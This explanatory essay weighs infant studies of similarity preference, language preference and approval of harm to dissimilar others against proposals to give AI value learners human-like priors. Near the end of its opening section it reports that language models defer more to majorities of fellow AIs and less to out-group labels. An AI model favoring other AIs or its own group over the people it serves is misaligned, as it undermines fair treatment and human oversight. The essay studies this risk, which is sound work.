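# Infants' preference for people like themselves, and whether AI value learners should be given human-like priors

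## What is the worry about giving an AI the built-in preferences of human infants?

In an experiment that the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues published in 2013, babies of 9 and 14 months chose between graham crackers and green beans, then watched a rabbit puppet that had either the same taste or the opposite one. The rabbit dropped a ball it was playing with. One dog puppet gave the ball back, and another ran off with it. When an experimenter held out the two dogs, most babies reached for the dog that gave the ball back if the rabbit shared their taste, but for the dog that took it if the rabbit had the opposite taste.

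When the University of British Columbia announced the result, Hamlin suggested that the babies may enjoy seeing harm come to someone they dislike, or may already understand that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Either way, the babies' reaction to the theft depended on who was robbed.

This matters outside developmental psychology because some researchers want to build AI systems that start out with human-like social and moral tendencies, and some of them point to babies as evidence of what those tendencies are. They are trying to solve the alignment problem, which Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe as making sure that AI systems are properly aligned with an appropriate set of values. Dale and Saad divide the problem into a normative question (which values?) and a technical one (how to get a system to act on them). If the answer to the normative question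 is roughly the values humans are born with, it matters whether those include siding with the thief.

### What a value learner starts with

A value learner is an AI system that works out what to value from evidence such as human behavior, choices or feedback, instead of being given a fixed goal. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down human values in full. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, describes the hope that a system that starts close enough to human values will want to help people, and should then converge on those values as it learns. According to the post, the system still needs at least a definition of "human values" to start from.

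Observing behavior isn't enough, because behavior is ambiguous. Suppose a system sees that a woman drinks tea every morning. She may prefer tea, her coffee machine may be broken, or her doctor may have forbidden coffee. The observations fit all of these explanations, so which one the system settles on depends partly on its prior, which is what a learner assumes or favors before seeing any evidence. Children have priors too. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017), who study how people learn to weigh one person's interests against another's, hold that all learning depends in some form on innate structures. So a designer cannot avoid giving the system a prior. If the designer doesn't choose one, the architecture and training data will determine it.

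The worry depends on a distinction between two kinds of prior. One kind, a predictive prior, is a starting belief about how things are, which evidence can correct. Suppose a man moves to a new town 80% confident that its buses are unreliable, arriving on time one day in four, rather than reliable, arriving on time three days in four. He then sees five buses in a row arrive on time. An on-time bus is three times as likely if the service is reliable, so each one divides his initial odds of four to one in favor of "unreliable" by three. After five buses the odds are 4 to 243, and his confidence has dropped from 80% to under 2%.

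An evaluative prior is a starting tendency to count some outcomes or individuals as better, or as mattering more. Suppose two children scrape their knees, and a father minds his daughter's pain twice as much as the pain of a stranger's child. If a doctor convinced him that both knees hurt equally, he would still run to his daughter, because his preference doesn't depend on a false belief about the pain. If his concern is 2 × (her pain) + 1 × (the other child's pain), evidence can change his estimates of the two pains, but it won't by itself change the weights of 2 and 1. An argument about fairness might change them.

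The line between predictive and evaluative priors is harder to draw in a value learner than in the father, because what people value is itself a question of fact. A system that starts by assuming "people probably care more about their own kind" has a predictive prior, which a few thousand observations of generous strangers would correct. A system that itself gives some people more weight has an evaluative prior. It could learn that everyone around it disapproves and still keep its preference. "Human-like priors" covers both kinds, but the worry applies far more strongly to evaluative ones.

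### Innate, early, universal

A trait is innate if it is not acquired by learning. Appearing early or being shared by everyone does not prove that a trait is innate, though people often treat these properties as proof.

A trait can appear early or be nearly universal without being innate. *Early Origins of Identity* (DeJesus, Liberman and Kinzler, 2020) reports that newborns prefer their mother's voice to other voices right after birth, but they learn this preference by hearing her in the womb. Nearly everyone learns that fire burns, because fire burns everywhere. Innate traits can also appear late or vary between people. Adult molars come in years after birth without any instruction, and blood groups differ from person to person.

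The three are harder to distinguish in moral tendencies. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow that some aspects of morality may be innate, yet some societies regard hiring a relative as corruption while others regard it as a duty. These differing adult judgments may or may not rest on a shared inclination toward kin. Hamlin told ScienceBlog that a study of newborns did not settle whether morality is learned or innate, though she thought it favored the view that some parts are built in.

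An engineer could make the serious mistake of building a learned pattern into an AI as if it were innate. Infants look longer at faces of their own race, for example, but *The Origins of Social Categorization* (Liberman, Woodward and Kinzler, 2017) reports that infants who regularly see faces of several races do not. The pattern therefore reflects the faces infants see around them.

### Liking someone similar and favoring a group

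The baby who liked crackers showed, at most, a similarity preference, meaning that she favored an individual because it shared a trait or taste with her. An in-group preference means favoring members of one's own group over members of other groups. The two often lead to the same choice, and headlines about "racist babies" conflate them.

Liberman and colleagues give a good reason for separating preference from social categorization. Adults' favoritism toward an in-group is impersonal, extending to members they have never met and who will never know of it. A baby could like one puppet and not another without sorting either into a category, even one as simple as "like me". Liberman and colleagues compare this with the finding that infants look longer at attractive faces, which few people would take as evidence that infants have a concept of attractive people as a kind. People can also categorize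 without having a preference, as when someone uses the group "Italian" to guess what language a stranger speaks or what she eats, but neither likes nor dislikes Italians.

Children show full group favoritism even when the groups are arbitrary. In *Not Noble Savages after all*, Wynn, Bloom and colleagues (2018) cite studies in which children favored classmates who had been randomly given the same color of T-shirt. The researchers suspect that a preference for similar others drives this early division into Us and Them, but the infant experiments alone do not establish that one grows into the other.

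### How to ask a baby

Since babies cannot answer questions, psychologists infer their preferences from what they do. In the reaching measure, an experimenter holds out two puppets or toys and counts the one that the infant first looks at and touches as the preferred one. Each baby usually makes one choice, and the researcher tests whether the group's split differs from the fifty-fifty expected by chance. In a small group, one baby's choice can determine whether the result is statistically significant, which conventionally means that chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 5% of the time. If 12 babies out of 16 reach for the same puppet, that probability is about 8%, and if 13 do, it is about 2%.

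Three-month-old infants cannot reach reliably, so researchers measure how long they look at something and infer preference or surprise from that. In a preferential-looking study, two faces or characters appear, and researchers interpret a longer look as liking. In a violation-of-expectation study, the infant watches an event, and researchers interpret a longer look as surprise. Liberman and colleagues, for example, describe infants who looked longer when two English speakers turned away from each other, and when speakers of two different languages made friends, as if each outcome were unexpected. An observer can't distinguish preference from surprise by the look alone, so the study's design has to settle which it is. Pun, Ferera and colleagues (2017) point out that even when looking does reflect preference, a baby who looks longer at a native speaker may like the familiar person, dislike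 the unfamiliar one, or both. This matters for the worry about AI because liking familiar people is very different from disliking unfamiliar ones.

The helper-hinderer task can use either measure. Infants watch one character help a third and another obstruct it, then choose between the two. *Baby biases*, from the US National Science Foundation, describes the version for three-month-olds, in which a triangle helps a red circle with googly eyes climb a hill and a square pushes it back down. The babies looked longer at the triangle. Wynn and colleagues regard the preference for helpers as robust, but the result is now in serious doubt. An international replication with more than 1,000 infants, summarized in Neuroscience News' *Study Challenges the Idea of Innate Morality*, found an even split between helper and hinderer. The puppet show with the stolen ball adds the victim's tastes to this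 task.

Even when a result is solid, the baby's reasons remain unknown. Laura Namy, a program director at NSF, said that infants do respond differently depending on what they have seen, and that a moral judgment is the most straightforward explanation, though there may be others.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the worry can take the form of an argument:

1. Infants favor individuals who are similar to them and approve of harm to individuals who are not.
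2. This tendency is innate.
3. Proposals to give AI systems human-like priors would copy it.
4. A value learner that had it would be worse for it, and further learning would not remove it.
5. Designers cannot easily leave it out and keep the human tendencies they do want.

If all five claims hold, then starting an AI off with a human infant's moral dispositions is a bad idea, or at least a much riskier one than it sounds. No single work seems to make the whole argument. It is pieced together here from the literature, and several of the people whose work it draws on would reject the conclusion.

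The psychological half of the worry comes mostly from the laboratory that Karen Wynn ran at Yale. Wynn and colleagues write that infants appear to actively dislike those whose views differ from their own, call young children selective altruists at best, and agree with researchers who propose an innate basis for human morality. This last claim concerns morality in general, so a person could accept it and still think that infants' preference for seeing someone with different food tastes robbed is learned or doesn't exist.

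*From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach to Heterogenous AGI* (2023) cites the preference of 6- to 10-month-olds for helpers as a sign that morality is innate, and recommends hard-coding moral principles into hardware. It is hard to justify relying on that finding while ignoring infants' preference for those like themselves, which the same researchers found using the same kind of puppets. Other proposals start from the values of mammals, as in *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), or from innate human social drives, as in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. There is a reasonable case for these proposals. The *Notes* argue that if humans are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably are too, and if humans are not, the prospects are bleak whatever anyone builds.

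The closest thing to an explicit claim that the tendency would do harm appears in an argument among LessWrong readers. Under *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a commenter objected that deriving values from evolutionary psychology is likely to push toward tribalism, since concern for everyone is a late and strange development in human history. The post's author replied that people who reflect on a world with eight billion people and nuclear weapons have reason to count the whole species, plus its pets, as their tribe. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other right now. They disagree about whether reflection reliably widens parochial concern, which gives more weight to those who are near or similar simply because they are.

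Evidence from Wynn and colleagues suggests that people can overcome their early biases. Babies discriminate by accent, but many adults reject doing so, and Wynn and colleagues credit culture and reason with moving people past their first biases at least some of the time. So in humans, learning sometimes removes the tendency, or at least overrules it. Whether the same would happen in a machine depends on whether its learning can change its evaluative priors, and the example of a father's calculations about scraped knees suggests that this is not automatic. The danger also depends on how wrong the values are. Dale and Saad distinguish slightly mistaken values, where an AI that shared them might still produce tolerable outcomes, from values that are wrong in ways of immense moral significance, where they would expect catastrophe. They add that this would not obviously be a worse catastrophe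 than the ones humans already cause by acting on those values.

The obvious reply to this worry is that engineers can copy the kindness and leave out the spite. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, which proposes building refined versions of human moral cognition into AI, considers this reply but doubts it, because a capacity to love one's neighbor may bring with it a capacity to hate whoever kills the neighbor. *Social drives 1* hypothesizes a brain circuit with a friend-or-enemy setting: on one setting it rewards seeing others happy, and on the other it rewards seeing them suffer. If the brain works like that, the same mechanism produces both sympathy and spite. That circuit is a conjecture, though, and *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* still argues that human-like moral cognition is worth copying, because it includes the ability to criticize itself.

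The infant experiments bear on only the first two of the five premises, the two that matter most to a designer who plans to copy what is innate. A system that learns from human behavior or text could pick up favoritism from adults whether or not babies have it, and this may already have happened. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that language models, which have no evolutionary past or infancy, go along less with a majority when a label marks it as the other group, even if the label is as empty as Blue or Green. This drop was larger than the increase when the label marked the majority as their own group. The largest increase came when the majority was made up of fellow AIs, which raises the question of whether a machine given a baby's preference for those like itself would favor other AIs. The models did not go along less with human majorities. That may be a benefit of training them to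 take people seriously, or it may only mean that they already assumed their unlabeled peers were human.

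## Do infants favor people who share their tastes, language or accent?

The argument's first premise contains a mild claim, that babies favor individuals who are like them, and a disturbing one about harm. The evidence for the mild claim comes mostly from experiments with puppets that share a baby's taste in food and with strangers who speak the baby's language.

### Crackers and green beans

Mahajan and Wynn (2012), in *Origins of "Us" versus "Them"*, tested babies of about 11 months, who could not yet talk. Each baby chose between graham crackers and green beans, and the experimenters took the food it picked up first as its preference. The baby then watched a short show with two puppets. One puppet dipped its face into the crackers, made eating noises and said in a high voice that it liked them, then tried the beans and said in a low voice that it did not. The other puppet had the opposite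 tastes. When an experimenter held out both puppets, 27 of the 32 babies (84%) reached for the one that shared their taste. If babies chose at random, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 9,000 experiments.

Another 16 babies saw the same show but picked a puppet before they picked a food. Seven of them (44%) picked the puppet whose taste turned out to match their own, close to the half expected by chance. If only chance were at work, a gap as wide as the one between 84% and 44% would appear less than 1% of the time.

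Mahajan and Wynn varied the order to test whether a similarity has to stand out before it affects a baby's choice. A baby who has just reached for crackers can notice that one puppet likes crackers too, while a baby who hasn't yet chosen has less to compare the puppets with. If so, the preference is real but shallow, since the babies in the second group presumably had tastes in food as well, but these had no visible effect on which puppet they wanted.

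Parents may instead have influenced the infants' choices. *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants’ Preference for Similar Others* (Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the experiment and did not find the preference, points out that the order also changed what the parents knew. When the food choice came first, parents had seen it and knew which puppet matched, so they could have unintentionally leaned or tensed with the baby in their lap, whereas when it came last they could not have known which puppet would match. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues saw no sign of parental influence when they looked for it in their own small groups, so this explanation is only a possibility. Researchers could rule it out by having parents close their eyes during the food choice as well as the puppet choice.

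Comparing the two orders in Mahajan and Wynn's experiment weakens another worry, that babies like any puppet that likes crackers, whatever they themselves prefer. Three quarters of the babies chose crackers over beans, so if the worry were right, about 75% would seem to choose a similar puppet even without any sense of similarity. Assuming crackers were equally popular in both groups, this would happen in both orders, but fewer than half chose the similar puppet when the food came last.

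Grabbing from a bowl once is also weak evidence of a taste. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues cite an experiment that offered 48 infants red and purple Cheerios four times. Fourteen infants took the same color every time, and another fourteen took each color twice. Some of the babies who grabbed crackers may likewise have had no real preference, and so no shared taste to notice. Such noise should pull the result toward 50%, so 84% is surprisingly high.

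Mahajan and Wynn found that infants preferred individuals who shared their choices of clothing and toys as well as food, but not when the similarity was what they call "utterly arbitrary". Liberman and colleagues describe classic experiments in which adults favored their own group even though an experimenter had assigned them to it on invented grounds, such as being an "overestimator". Children similarly favor their own group when it is based on randomly assigned T-shirts. So arbitrary labels start to matter sometime in the few years after infancy.

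Mahajan and Wynn conclude that babies compare others with themselves and sort them into "like me" and "not like me", and that adult favoritism may grow out of an inherent preference for others like oneself, which culture then strengthens. Their experiments are better evidence that babies make this comparison than that the preference is inherent, since 11-month-olds have had time to learn it.

A baby might favor a puppet that shares its tastes without comparing the puppet to itself. A baby who has just chosen crackers thinks well of crackers, and some of that approval might transfer to a puppet that it associates with them. *Do You Do as I Do?* (Gerson, Bekkering and Hunnius, 2017) describes an experiment designed to separate this kind of association from comparison with oneself. Forty toddlers of about 19 months chose between two toys four times, with new toys each time. After each choice,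 a fox or raccoon puppet came out. For half of the toddlers, one puppet always chose the same toy as the child, and the other always chose the toy the child hadn't chosen. For the other half, the puppets instead asked an adult which toy they could have, and the adult always gave one puppet the child's choice and the other puppet the remaining toy.

Toddlers preferred to play with the similar puppet only when it had chosen its own toy, not when an adult had assigned it. If they had simply transferred their liking for the toy to the puppet, they should have behaved the same way in both halves of the experiment, because the same puppet went with the same toy in each. Toddlers who had watched the puppet choose also copied its choices among toys that neither of them had seen before. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues report a copying rate of 67%, against 52% for toddlers who had watched an adult assign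 the toys. They also note that the experimenter who ran the choices knew which puppet was which. This experimenter told each child aloud that "Mister Fox" had picked the same toy, which helped the toddlers notice the match. As far as anyone reports, Mahajan and Wynn's babies had no such help.

Gerson and colleagues also point out a gap in the earlier experiment. Mahajan and Wynn matched tastes on a single item and did not report where the babies looked. A baby might have reached for the similar puppet because it had watched that puppet longer, and the interesting question would then be why it watched longer.

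### English, Spanish and French

A shared language is a much more important similarity between strangers than a shared taste for crackers, and the experiments on it are stronger. Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke (2007), in *The native language of social cognition*, first tested infants of five to six months from English-speaking families near Boston. Each baby sat on a parent's lap and watched short films of two women talking in turn. The women then appeared side by side, smiling silently, and the researchers measured how long the baby looked at each. Because the women were silent during the test, a baby who looked longer at one of them was responding to who she was or to a memory of how she had sounded, rather than to speech it was hearing at the time.

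Both women spoke English to the first 22 infants, but one woman's film was played backward. Reversed speech has much the same mix of pitches and timing as ordinary speech but isn't a possible human language. In the silent test, the infants spent 61% of their looking time on the woman who had talked normally, and 17 of the 22 looked longer at her.

To check whether normal speech makes anything on the screen more attractive, the researchers played the same two soundtracks to 24 other infants over moving colored geometric shapes. Normal speech did not draw these infants to a shape as it had drawn others to the woman. In the silent test, they spent 51% of their looking time on the shape that had gone with normal speech, and 12 infants favored each shape.

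Because reversed English is nobody's native language, the next experiment compared English with Spanish, using 24 six-month-olds who heard only English at home. These infants also spent 61% of their looking time on the English speaker, and 19 of the 24 favored her. The women were bilingual, and each spoke English for some infants and Spanish for others, so a difference in their attractiveness can't explain the result.

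Accent had a weaker effect. Twenty-four infants, half in Paris and half in Boston, saw two women speak the infants' own language, one with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. The same two women spoke French in Paris and English in Boston, so each was the native speaker in one city and the foreigner in the other. Infants spent 56.5% of their looking time on the native-accented woman. Kinzler and colleagues call this significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only departures in the predicted direction and so gives half the probability of a two-tailed test. The two-tailed probability is between 6% and 7%, just above the usual 5% limit. The number of infants who favored the native accent is stronger evidence. Eighteen of the 24 did, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Accent probably has a small effect at this age.

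Infants may look longer at someone without wanting to interact with her, so Kinzler and colleagues tested whose toy 32 ten-month-olds would take, 16 in Boston and 16 in Paris. A French speaker and an English speaker appeared life-size on a screen behind a table, and each talked to the baby for 15 seconds. Silently and in unison, they then held up identical plush animals, smiled, and lowered them as if handing them over. As the toys disappeared from the screen, two real ones appeared on the table in front of the baby. Over four rounds, the Boston babies reached more often for the English speaker's toy and the Paris babies for the French speaker's. The women and the toys were the same in both cities, so the difference must come from the babies.

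This is the best single result on infants' preference for similar people, although the sample of 16 babies per city is small. The study measured an action, not just a gaze. Its design also controlled for one woman being more appealing than the other, and the two groups of babies showed opposite preferences, as the hypothesis predicted.

Kinzler and colleagues also tested five-year-olds, who could state their preferences. Eight American children saw photographs of pairs of unfamiliar children, heard a voice for each, and said which they would like as a friend. They chose English speakers over French speakers. Eight others chose children with American accents over children with French accents just as strongly. Trouble understanding the speech didn't explain the accent preference, because another eight children of the same age correctly answered 87% of the questions about French-accented speech.

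Language also affects what babies will eat. Gerson and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Kristin Shutts, Kinzler, Spelke and a colleague, in which 12-month-olds chose food that a native speaker had eaten over food that a foreign speaker had eaten. Part of the reason may be that babies are bad at judging food. Shutts, Kinzler and DeJesus (2013) note that nonhuman primates, like older children and adults, sort foods mainly by color, texture and smell, but that infants give these properties no more weight than less relevant ones. Babies who can't tell what is edible benefit from watching other people, and they have to decide which people to watch.

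Valli (2016), in *Babies chew on subtle social, cultural cues at mealtime*, describes research in which one-year-olds expected two people to like the same foods, unless the two belonged to different groups, such as speakers of different languages. Liberman and colleagues add that infants don't treat a shared taste in objects the same way. But a baby can predict that two people will eat alike without liking either of them.

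### Why not race?

If babies preferred whoever was most familiar in any respect, then babies who see mostly faces of their own race should prefer people of that race, just as they prefer people who sound like their parents. Kinzler and Spelke (2011), in *Do infants show social preferences for people differing in race?*, tested this by repeating the toy experiment with a White woman and a Black woman on the screen, who either both stayed silent or both spoke the babies' own language. The 24 babies were White and ten months old. Over four rounds, they took an average of 1.29 toys from the White woman and 1.66 from the Black woman. Eleven babies took more from the Black woman, six took more from the White woman, and seven took equal numbers. Both differences are well within chance.

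Toddlers also showed no racial preference. Kinzler and Spelke let 24 White children between two and a half and three give presents to the women on the screen, one present at a time. Sixteen gave one to each woman. Of the first presents, 11 went to the White woman and 12 to the Black woman, so taking turns was not hiding a preference. But when 12 White children aged five and six saw the same two women, 10 chose the White woman as a friend. Eleven of the 12 also predicted that babies would take toys from her, though the babies had not favored her.

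Kinzler and Spelke conclude that social preferences based on race emerge between two and a half and five years of age. The toy experiment suggests that young infants look longer at faces of the race they see most because familiar kinds of faces are easier to process, and that this has little or no effect on whom they will interact with. The same doubt applies to infants' longer looks at native speakers, but the toy experiments in Paris and Boston help answer it.

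The experiment's conclusions are limited because it used only 24 babies, all of them White, and two actresses. The bilingual women in the Spanish experiment could swap roles, but the actresses could not swap races. If the Black woman happened to have the more engaging smile, that could have hidden a mild preference for the White woman. Kinzler and Spelke allow that their methods may have missed an incipient preference, but argue that it would have to be fragile compared with the preference for native speakers, which the same method had detected in samples of 16.

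Kinzler and Spelke offer several conjectures about why language would matter to infants when race does not. Babies hear their mother's language before birth, but only begin to look longer at own-race faces at about three months. Neighboring groups in the distant past probably sounded different but looked much alike, so evolution may have favored attention to speech as a sign of group membership. Children may also think of language as something inside a person and of skin color as something on the surface. The toy experiment doesn't directly support any of these conjectures, and the first requires nothing innate beyond an ability to learn from what one hears.

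### Pooling the language studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, usually expressed as an effect size. The effect size here is d, which is the size of a difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically vary. In the English and Spanish experiment, infants gave the English speaker 61.25% of their looking on average, 11.25 points more than an even split. The published test result implies a standard deviation of about 21 points, so d is 11.25 divided by 21, or about 0.54. If the infants' scores follow a bell curve, a d of that size means that around 70% of infants lean toward the native speaker. At a d of zero, half would.

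*Something About the Way You Speak* (Spence, Hornsey and Imuta, 2021) combined 131 effect sizes from 2,680 children and found an overall preference for native speakers of d = 0.57. According to Medical Xpress' *Meta-analysis shows children prefer people who speak like them* (2021), the data came from 38 studies in 13 countries and the children had 15 first languages, a much broader base than Boston and Paris alone.

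It is less clear how much of this evidence concerns babies, because 0.57 is an average over children aged from 2 days to 11 years. Kinzler and colleagues tested 102 infants on speech, which is under 4% of 2,680. Spence and colleagues found no significant difference by age in the size of the preference. That is some reason to think the average holds for infants too, though comparing studies that also differ in method, language and kind of cue could miss a real change with age.

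Spence and colleagues report a d of 1.04 for accent, 0.44 for dialect and 0.39 for language. This order is surprising, because a foreign language differs more from what a child knows than a foreign accent does. The infants in the original experiments showed the opposite pattern, with a d, calculated as before, of about 0.54 for English over Spanish and only about 0.40 for accent. The five-year-olds who chose friends had a d of about 4.5 for accent, more than ten times the infants' figure, though the exact number is unreliable because there were only eight children. The large pooled effect for accent may therefore come largely from older children answering direct questions about friendship. However, Spence and colleagues also found no significant difference between studies that measured looking, behavior or explicit choice, which counts against this explanation. The safest reading is that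 1.04 describes children in general, and that the infant effect for accent is probably well below it.

Neither the children's cultural background nor their exposure to non-native speech made a significant difference. Bilingual children favored native speakers no less than monolingual children did (0.93 against 0.62), which suggests that hearing more than one language isn't enough to make a child lose the preference.

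Nearly all of these studies compare a native speaker with a non-native one, so the speaker who is similar to the child also sounds familiar. *How Do Similarity Cues Shape Children's Social Preference Inferences?* (Choi and Cooley, 2026) separated sharing a language from hearing a familiar one. It tested 144 children aged four to eight, although it asked about other people's friendships and not the children's own. Some of the children watched a person who spoke the same non-native language as one of two others, and then said which of the two that person liked to play with. The shared language had no detectable effect on their answers. Children who instead saw two people move in similar ways did expect them to get along. This hints that children attach more importance to their own language than to sharing a language as such. If the same is true of babies, "preference for similar others" is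 a slightly misleading name for what the language studies found, and Liberman and colleagues' description, an affinity for more familiar people, fits better.

### Liking someone or expecting to learn from her

Even if infants do prefer native speakers, the preference could reflect warmth toward them, coolness toward foreigners, or something other than a feeling about people.

Pun, Ferera and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of infants' social group evaluations*, tried to measure warmth and coolness separately using habituation, an infant's loss of interest in something it sees repeatedly. They reasoned that infants should lose interest sooner when an event fits their existing feelings, because it takes less effort to process. They showed 96 infants between 6 and 12 months old a puppet that spoke either English, which the infants knew, or French, which they did not. The puppet then either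 gave back a ball that another puppet had dropped or ran off with it. Each infant saw one version repeatedly until its looking time had fallen by half.

When the puppet gave the ball back, infants lost interest after an average of 7.0 showings if it had spoken English and 9.5 if it had spoken French. When it stole the ball, the language made no significant difference (8.5 showings for English, 8.2 for French). Pun and colleagues conclude that babies feel positively about speakers of a familiar language but do not yet feel negatively about speakers of an unfamiliar one, and five further experiments in the same paper support them. The evidence for the positive feelings is stronger, because the claim that babies lack negative feelings depends on failing to find a difference. Infants did lose interest in the French-speaking puppet somewhat sooner when it stole the ball than when it gave it back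 (8.2 showings against 9.5), as they would if they mildly disliked it. That gap was not significant, but groups of 24 infants are too small to exclude a weak effect.

Katarina Begus, Teodora Gliga and Victoria Southgate proposed a different explanation in 2016, that infants turn to native speakers because they expect to learn more from them. A baby near its first birthday has a whole language to acquire, and a Spanish speaker is a poor source of words for a baby learning English. If so, infants may prefer to listen to native speakers without liking them any more than other people.

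Much of the evidence fits the idea that babies favor people they can learn from. A baby has nothing to learn from a woman who talks backward or from a moving shape. Skin color doesn't indicate who can teach a baby to talk, which would explain why babies took toys from both women in the race experiment. The idea also fits the findings about crackers and beans. As Gerson and colleagues observe, someone who likes the food I like is a better guide to a food I haven't tried than someone who resembles me only in some other way. Their toddlers preferred the puppet that had chosen as they did and copied its later choices. The results with toys in Paris and Boston are harder to explain, since the toys were identical and nobody spoke while offering them. But a baby might still expect the woman it understands to show it what a toy does.

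The difference matters for anyone thinking of copying the preference in an AI. If babies like native speakers for their own sake, they have something close to an evaluative prior. If they are looking for good teachers, they have a predictive prior about who knows useful things, which experience can correct.

To test whether babies prefer native speakers because they want information or because they like people who sound like home, researchers could make the native speaker a bad teacher. She could call a shoe a ball and a cup a dog, while the foreign speaker handles unfamiliar toys with obvious skill. Babies who want information should then favor the foreign speaker, at least when there is a toy to learn about, while babies who like familiar speech should stay with the native speaker. Researchers could also watch babies who are too tired or frightened to care about learning, when either woman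 could comfort them. If babies like people who sound like home, they should still reach for the native speaker, whereas a desire for information would give them no reason to choose either woman.

Pun and colleagues' result is some evidence that infants like native speakers, since a baby who regarded them only as good sources of words would have no particular reason to associate them with giving back a ball. But the baby might simply expect people who sound familiar to behave well, which would also be a belief rather than a liking. Pun and colleagues recognize this as another possible explanation of their first experiment.

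Giving may be the most useful evidence so far, because a child learns nothing by handing over a present. Kinzler and Spelke report that two-and-a-half-year-olds in the United States and France, asked to give a present to either a French or an English speaker, reliably chose the speaker of their own language. This is difficult to explain as a search for information, unless the children wanted to win over someone who might teach them later. But these children had been talking for a year or more, and their reasons for giving may differ from a ten-month-old's reasons for reaching.

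## Do infants approve of harm to those who differ from them?

The first premise also includes the disturbing claim that infants approve when someone harms an individual unlike them. The main evidence is the stolen-ball experiment, which Kiley Hamlin, Neha Mahajan, Zoe Liberman and Karen Wynn published in 2013 as *Not Like Me = Bad*. Mahajan and Wynn had already found that babies reach for a puppet that shares their taste in food. The new experiment tested whether a puppet's tastes also change how babies respond to those who treat it well or badly.

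### The thief and the helper

The experiment had four phases. The first two followed Mahajan and Wynn's study. Each baby chose between crackers and beans, then watched one rabbit puppet prefer the same food and another say "yuck" to it.

In the third phase, a second experimenter put on the dropped-ball show with one of the rabbits, without knowing whether it was the similar or the dissimilar one. The dog that returned the ball (the helper) and the dog that ran off with it (the thief) took turns until the baby's looking times indicated that it had taken in the events. Finally, the first experimenter held out the two dogs, without knowing which was the thief or which rabbit had dropped the ball.

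The thief did the same thing in every version, so its appearance and movements can't explain why only some babies wanted it. The pattern was also the same whether babies chose crackers or beans, so they weren't simply favoring cracker-eaters.

A baby who picks the thief over the helper may like the thief, dislike the helper, or both. To find out which, Hamlin's team ran a second experiment. Each baby chose between one of these characters and a neutral puppet, which the baby had seen only jumping up and down alone. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

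| Rabbit that lost the ball | Choice | 9 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same taste as the baby | Helper over thief | 12 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Same taste as the baby | Helper over neutral puppet | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Same taste as the baby | Neutral puppet over thief | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Opposite taste | Thief over helper | 13 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Opposite taste | Thief over neutral puppet | 16 of 32, with the row below | 15 of 16 |
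| Opposite taste | Neutral puppet over helper | 16 of 32, with the row above | 13 of 16 |

When the rabbit had the opposite taste to theirs, the 14-month-olds preferred a thief to a neutral puppet that had done nothing to anyone, and preferred the neutral puppet to one that had returned a lost ball. Familiarity can't explain this pattern, because the infants had seen both the thief and the helper far more often than the neutral puppet and so would have chosen the helper over the neutral puppet too.

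Hamlin told the Yale Daily News that her team had expected babies to be confused when someone was nice to a rabbit they disliked, but that the babies weren't confused at all.

The evidence for 9-month-olds is weaker. Thirteen of 16 chose the thief over the helper when the rabbit had the opposite taste, but in the second experiment exactly half chose as the older babies did. Across both experiments that makes 29 of 48 babies, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Hamlin's team suggest that younger babies make the same kind of evaluation less robustly. The first experiment may have been easier, because a thief and a helper differ more from each other than either does from a bystander. The result of 13 out of 16 may also have been partly luck.

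The press releases gave this little attention. UBC News' *Friend or foe* (2013) announced that infants "as young as nine months" embrace those who pick on individuals who are different. The Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Prefer Individuals Who Harm Those That Aren’t Like Them* mentioned that the 9-month-olds showed no such preference in the second experiment. But it said "almost all" the infants at both ages preferred the thief when the rabbit had the opposite taste, which somewhat overstates 13 out of 16.

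The Association for Psychological Science also points out that earlier studies found that babies like those who are nice to complete strangers. Babies might therefore have favored the helper anyway, so the rows of the table in which the rabbit shared the baby's taste are weak evidence about similarity. The evidence for the disturbing claim is in the other three rows.

### How many babies were there?

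Hamlin's team write that 36 nine-month-olds took part in the first experiment, but their chart of the results shows two groups of 16, a total of 32. The chart is almost certainly right, at least about the babies whose choices they analyzed. Twelve and 13 babies out of 16 give the published 75% and 81%, and the published p-values. Thirty-six babies would make two groups of 18, and no number out of 18 gives either percentage.

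The most likely explanation is an error in the text. But if four more babies did take part, they could affect the result. If two of them saw the rabbit with the opposite taste and chose the helper, then 13 of 18 babies would have chosen the thief, rather than 13 of 16. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

In the abstract, the team give the combined samples as more than 200 infants. The second experiment included 128 babies, so the total is 180 if the text is right about the first experiment and 176 if the chart is. The team also tested 43 babies whom they excluded, and adding these brings the total to 223 or 219. The abstract's number therefore seems to include the excluded babies.

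In the first experiment, Hamlin's team excluded two 9-month-olds and four 14-month-olds because of procedural errors, fussiness or failure to choose. In the second, they excluded nine 9-month-olds and 28 of the 92 fourteen-month-olds tested. Of those 28, ten were fussy, ten would not choose a puppet, seven were excluded because of procedural errors and one because a parent interfered. The team speculate that the older babies found it hard to compare a neutral puppet with the others, and that the session was too long for them.

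Excluding babies who won't choose can inflate a preference, since they may be the ones who have none, but it can't explain the older babies' result. Twenty-eight of the 32 who saw the rabbit with the opposite taste chose as predicted. Even if all 20 fussy and undecided babies had been in that group and had split evenly, 38 of 52 (73%) would have chosen as predicted, still well above chance.

The result at 14 months is therefore strong for a study of its size, and the one at 9 months is weak. Both come from one research group that used the reaching measure, whose reliability is a separate question.

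### Babies and victims

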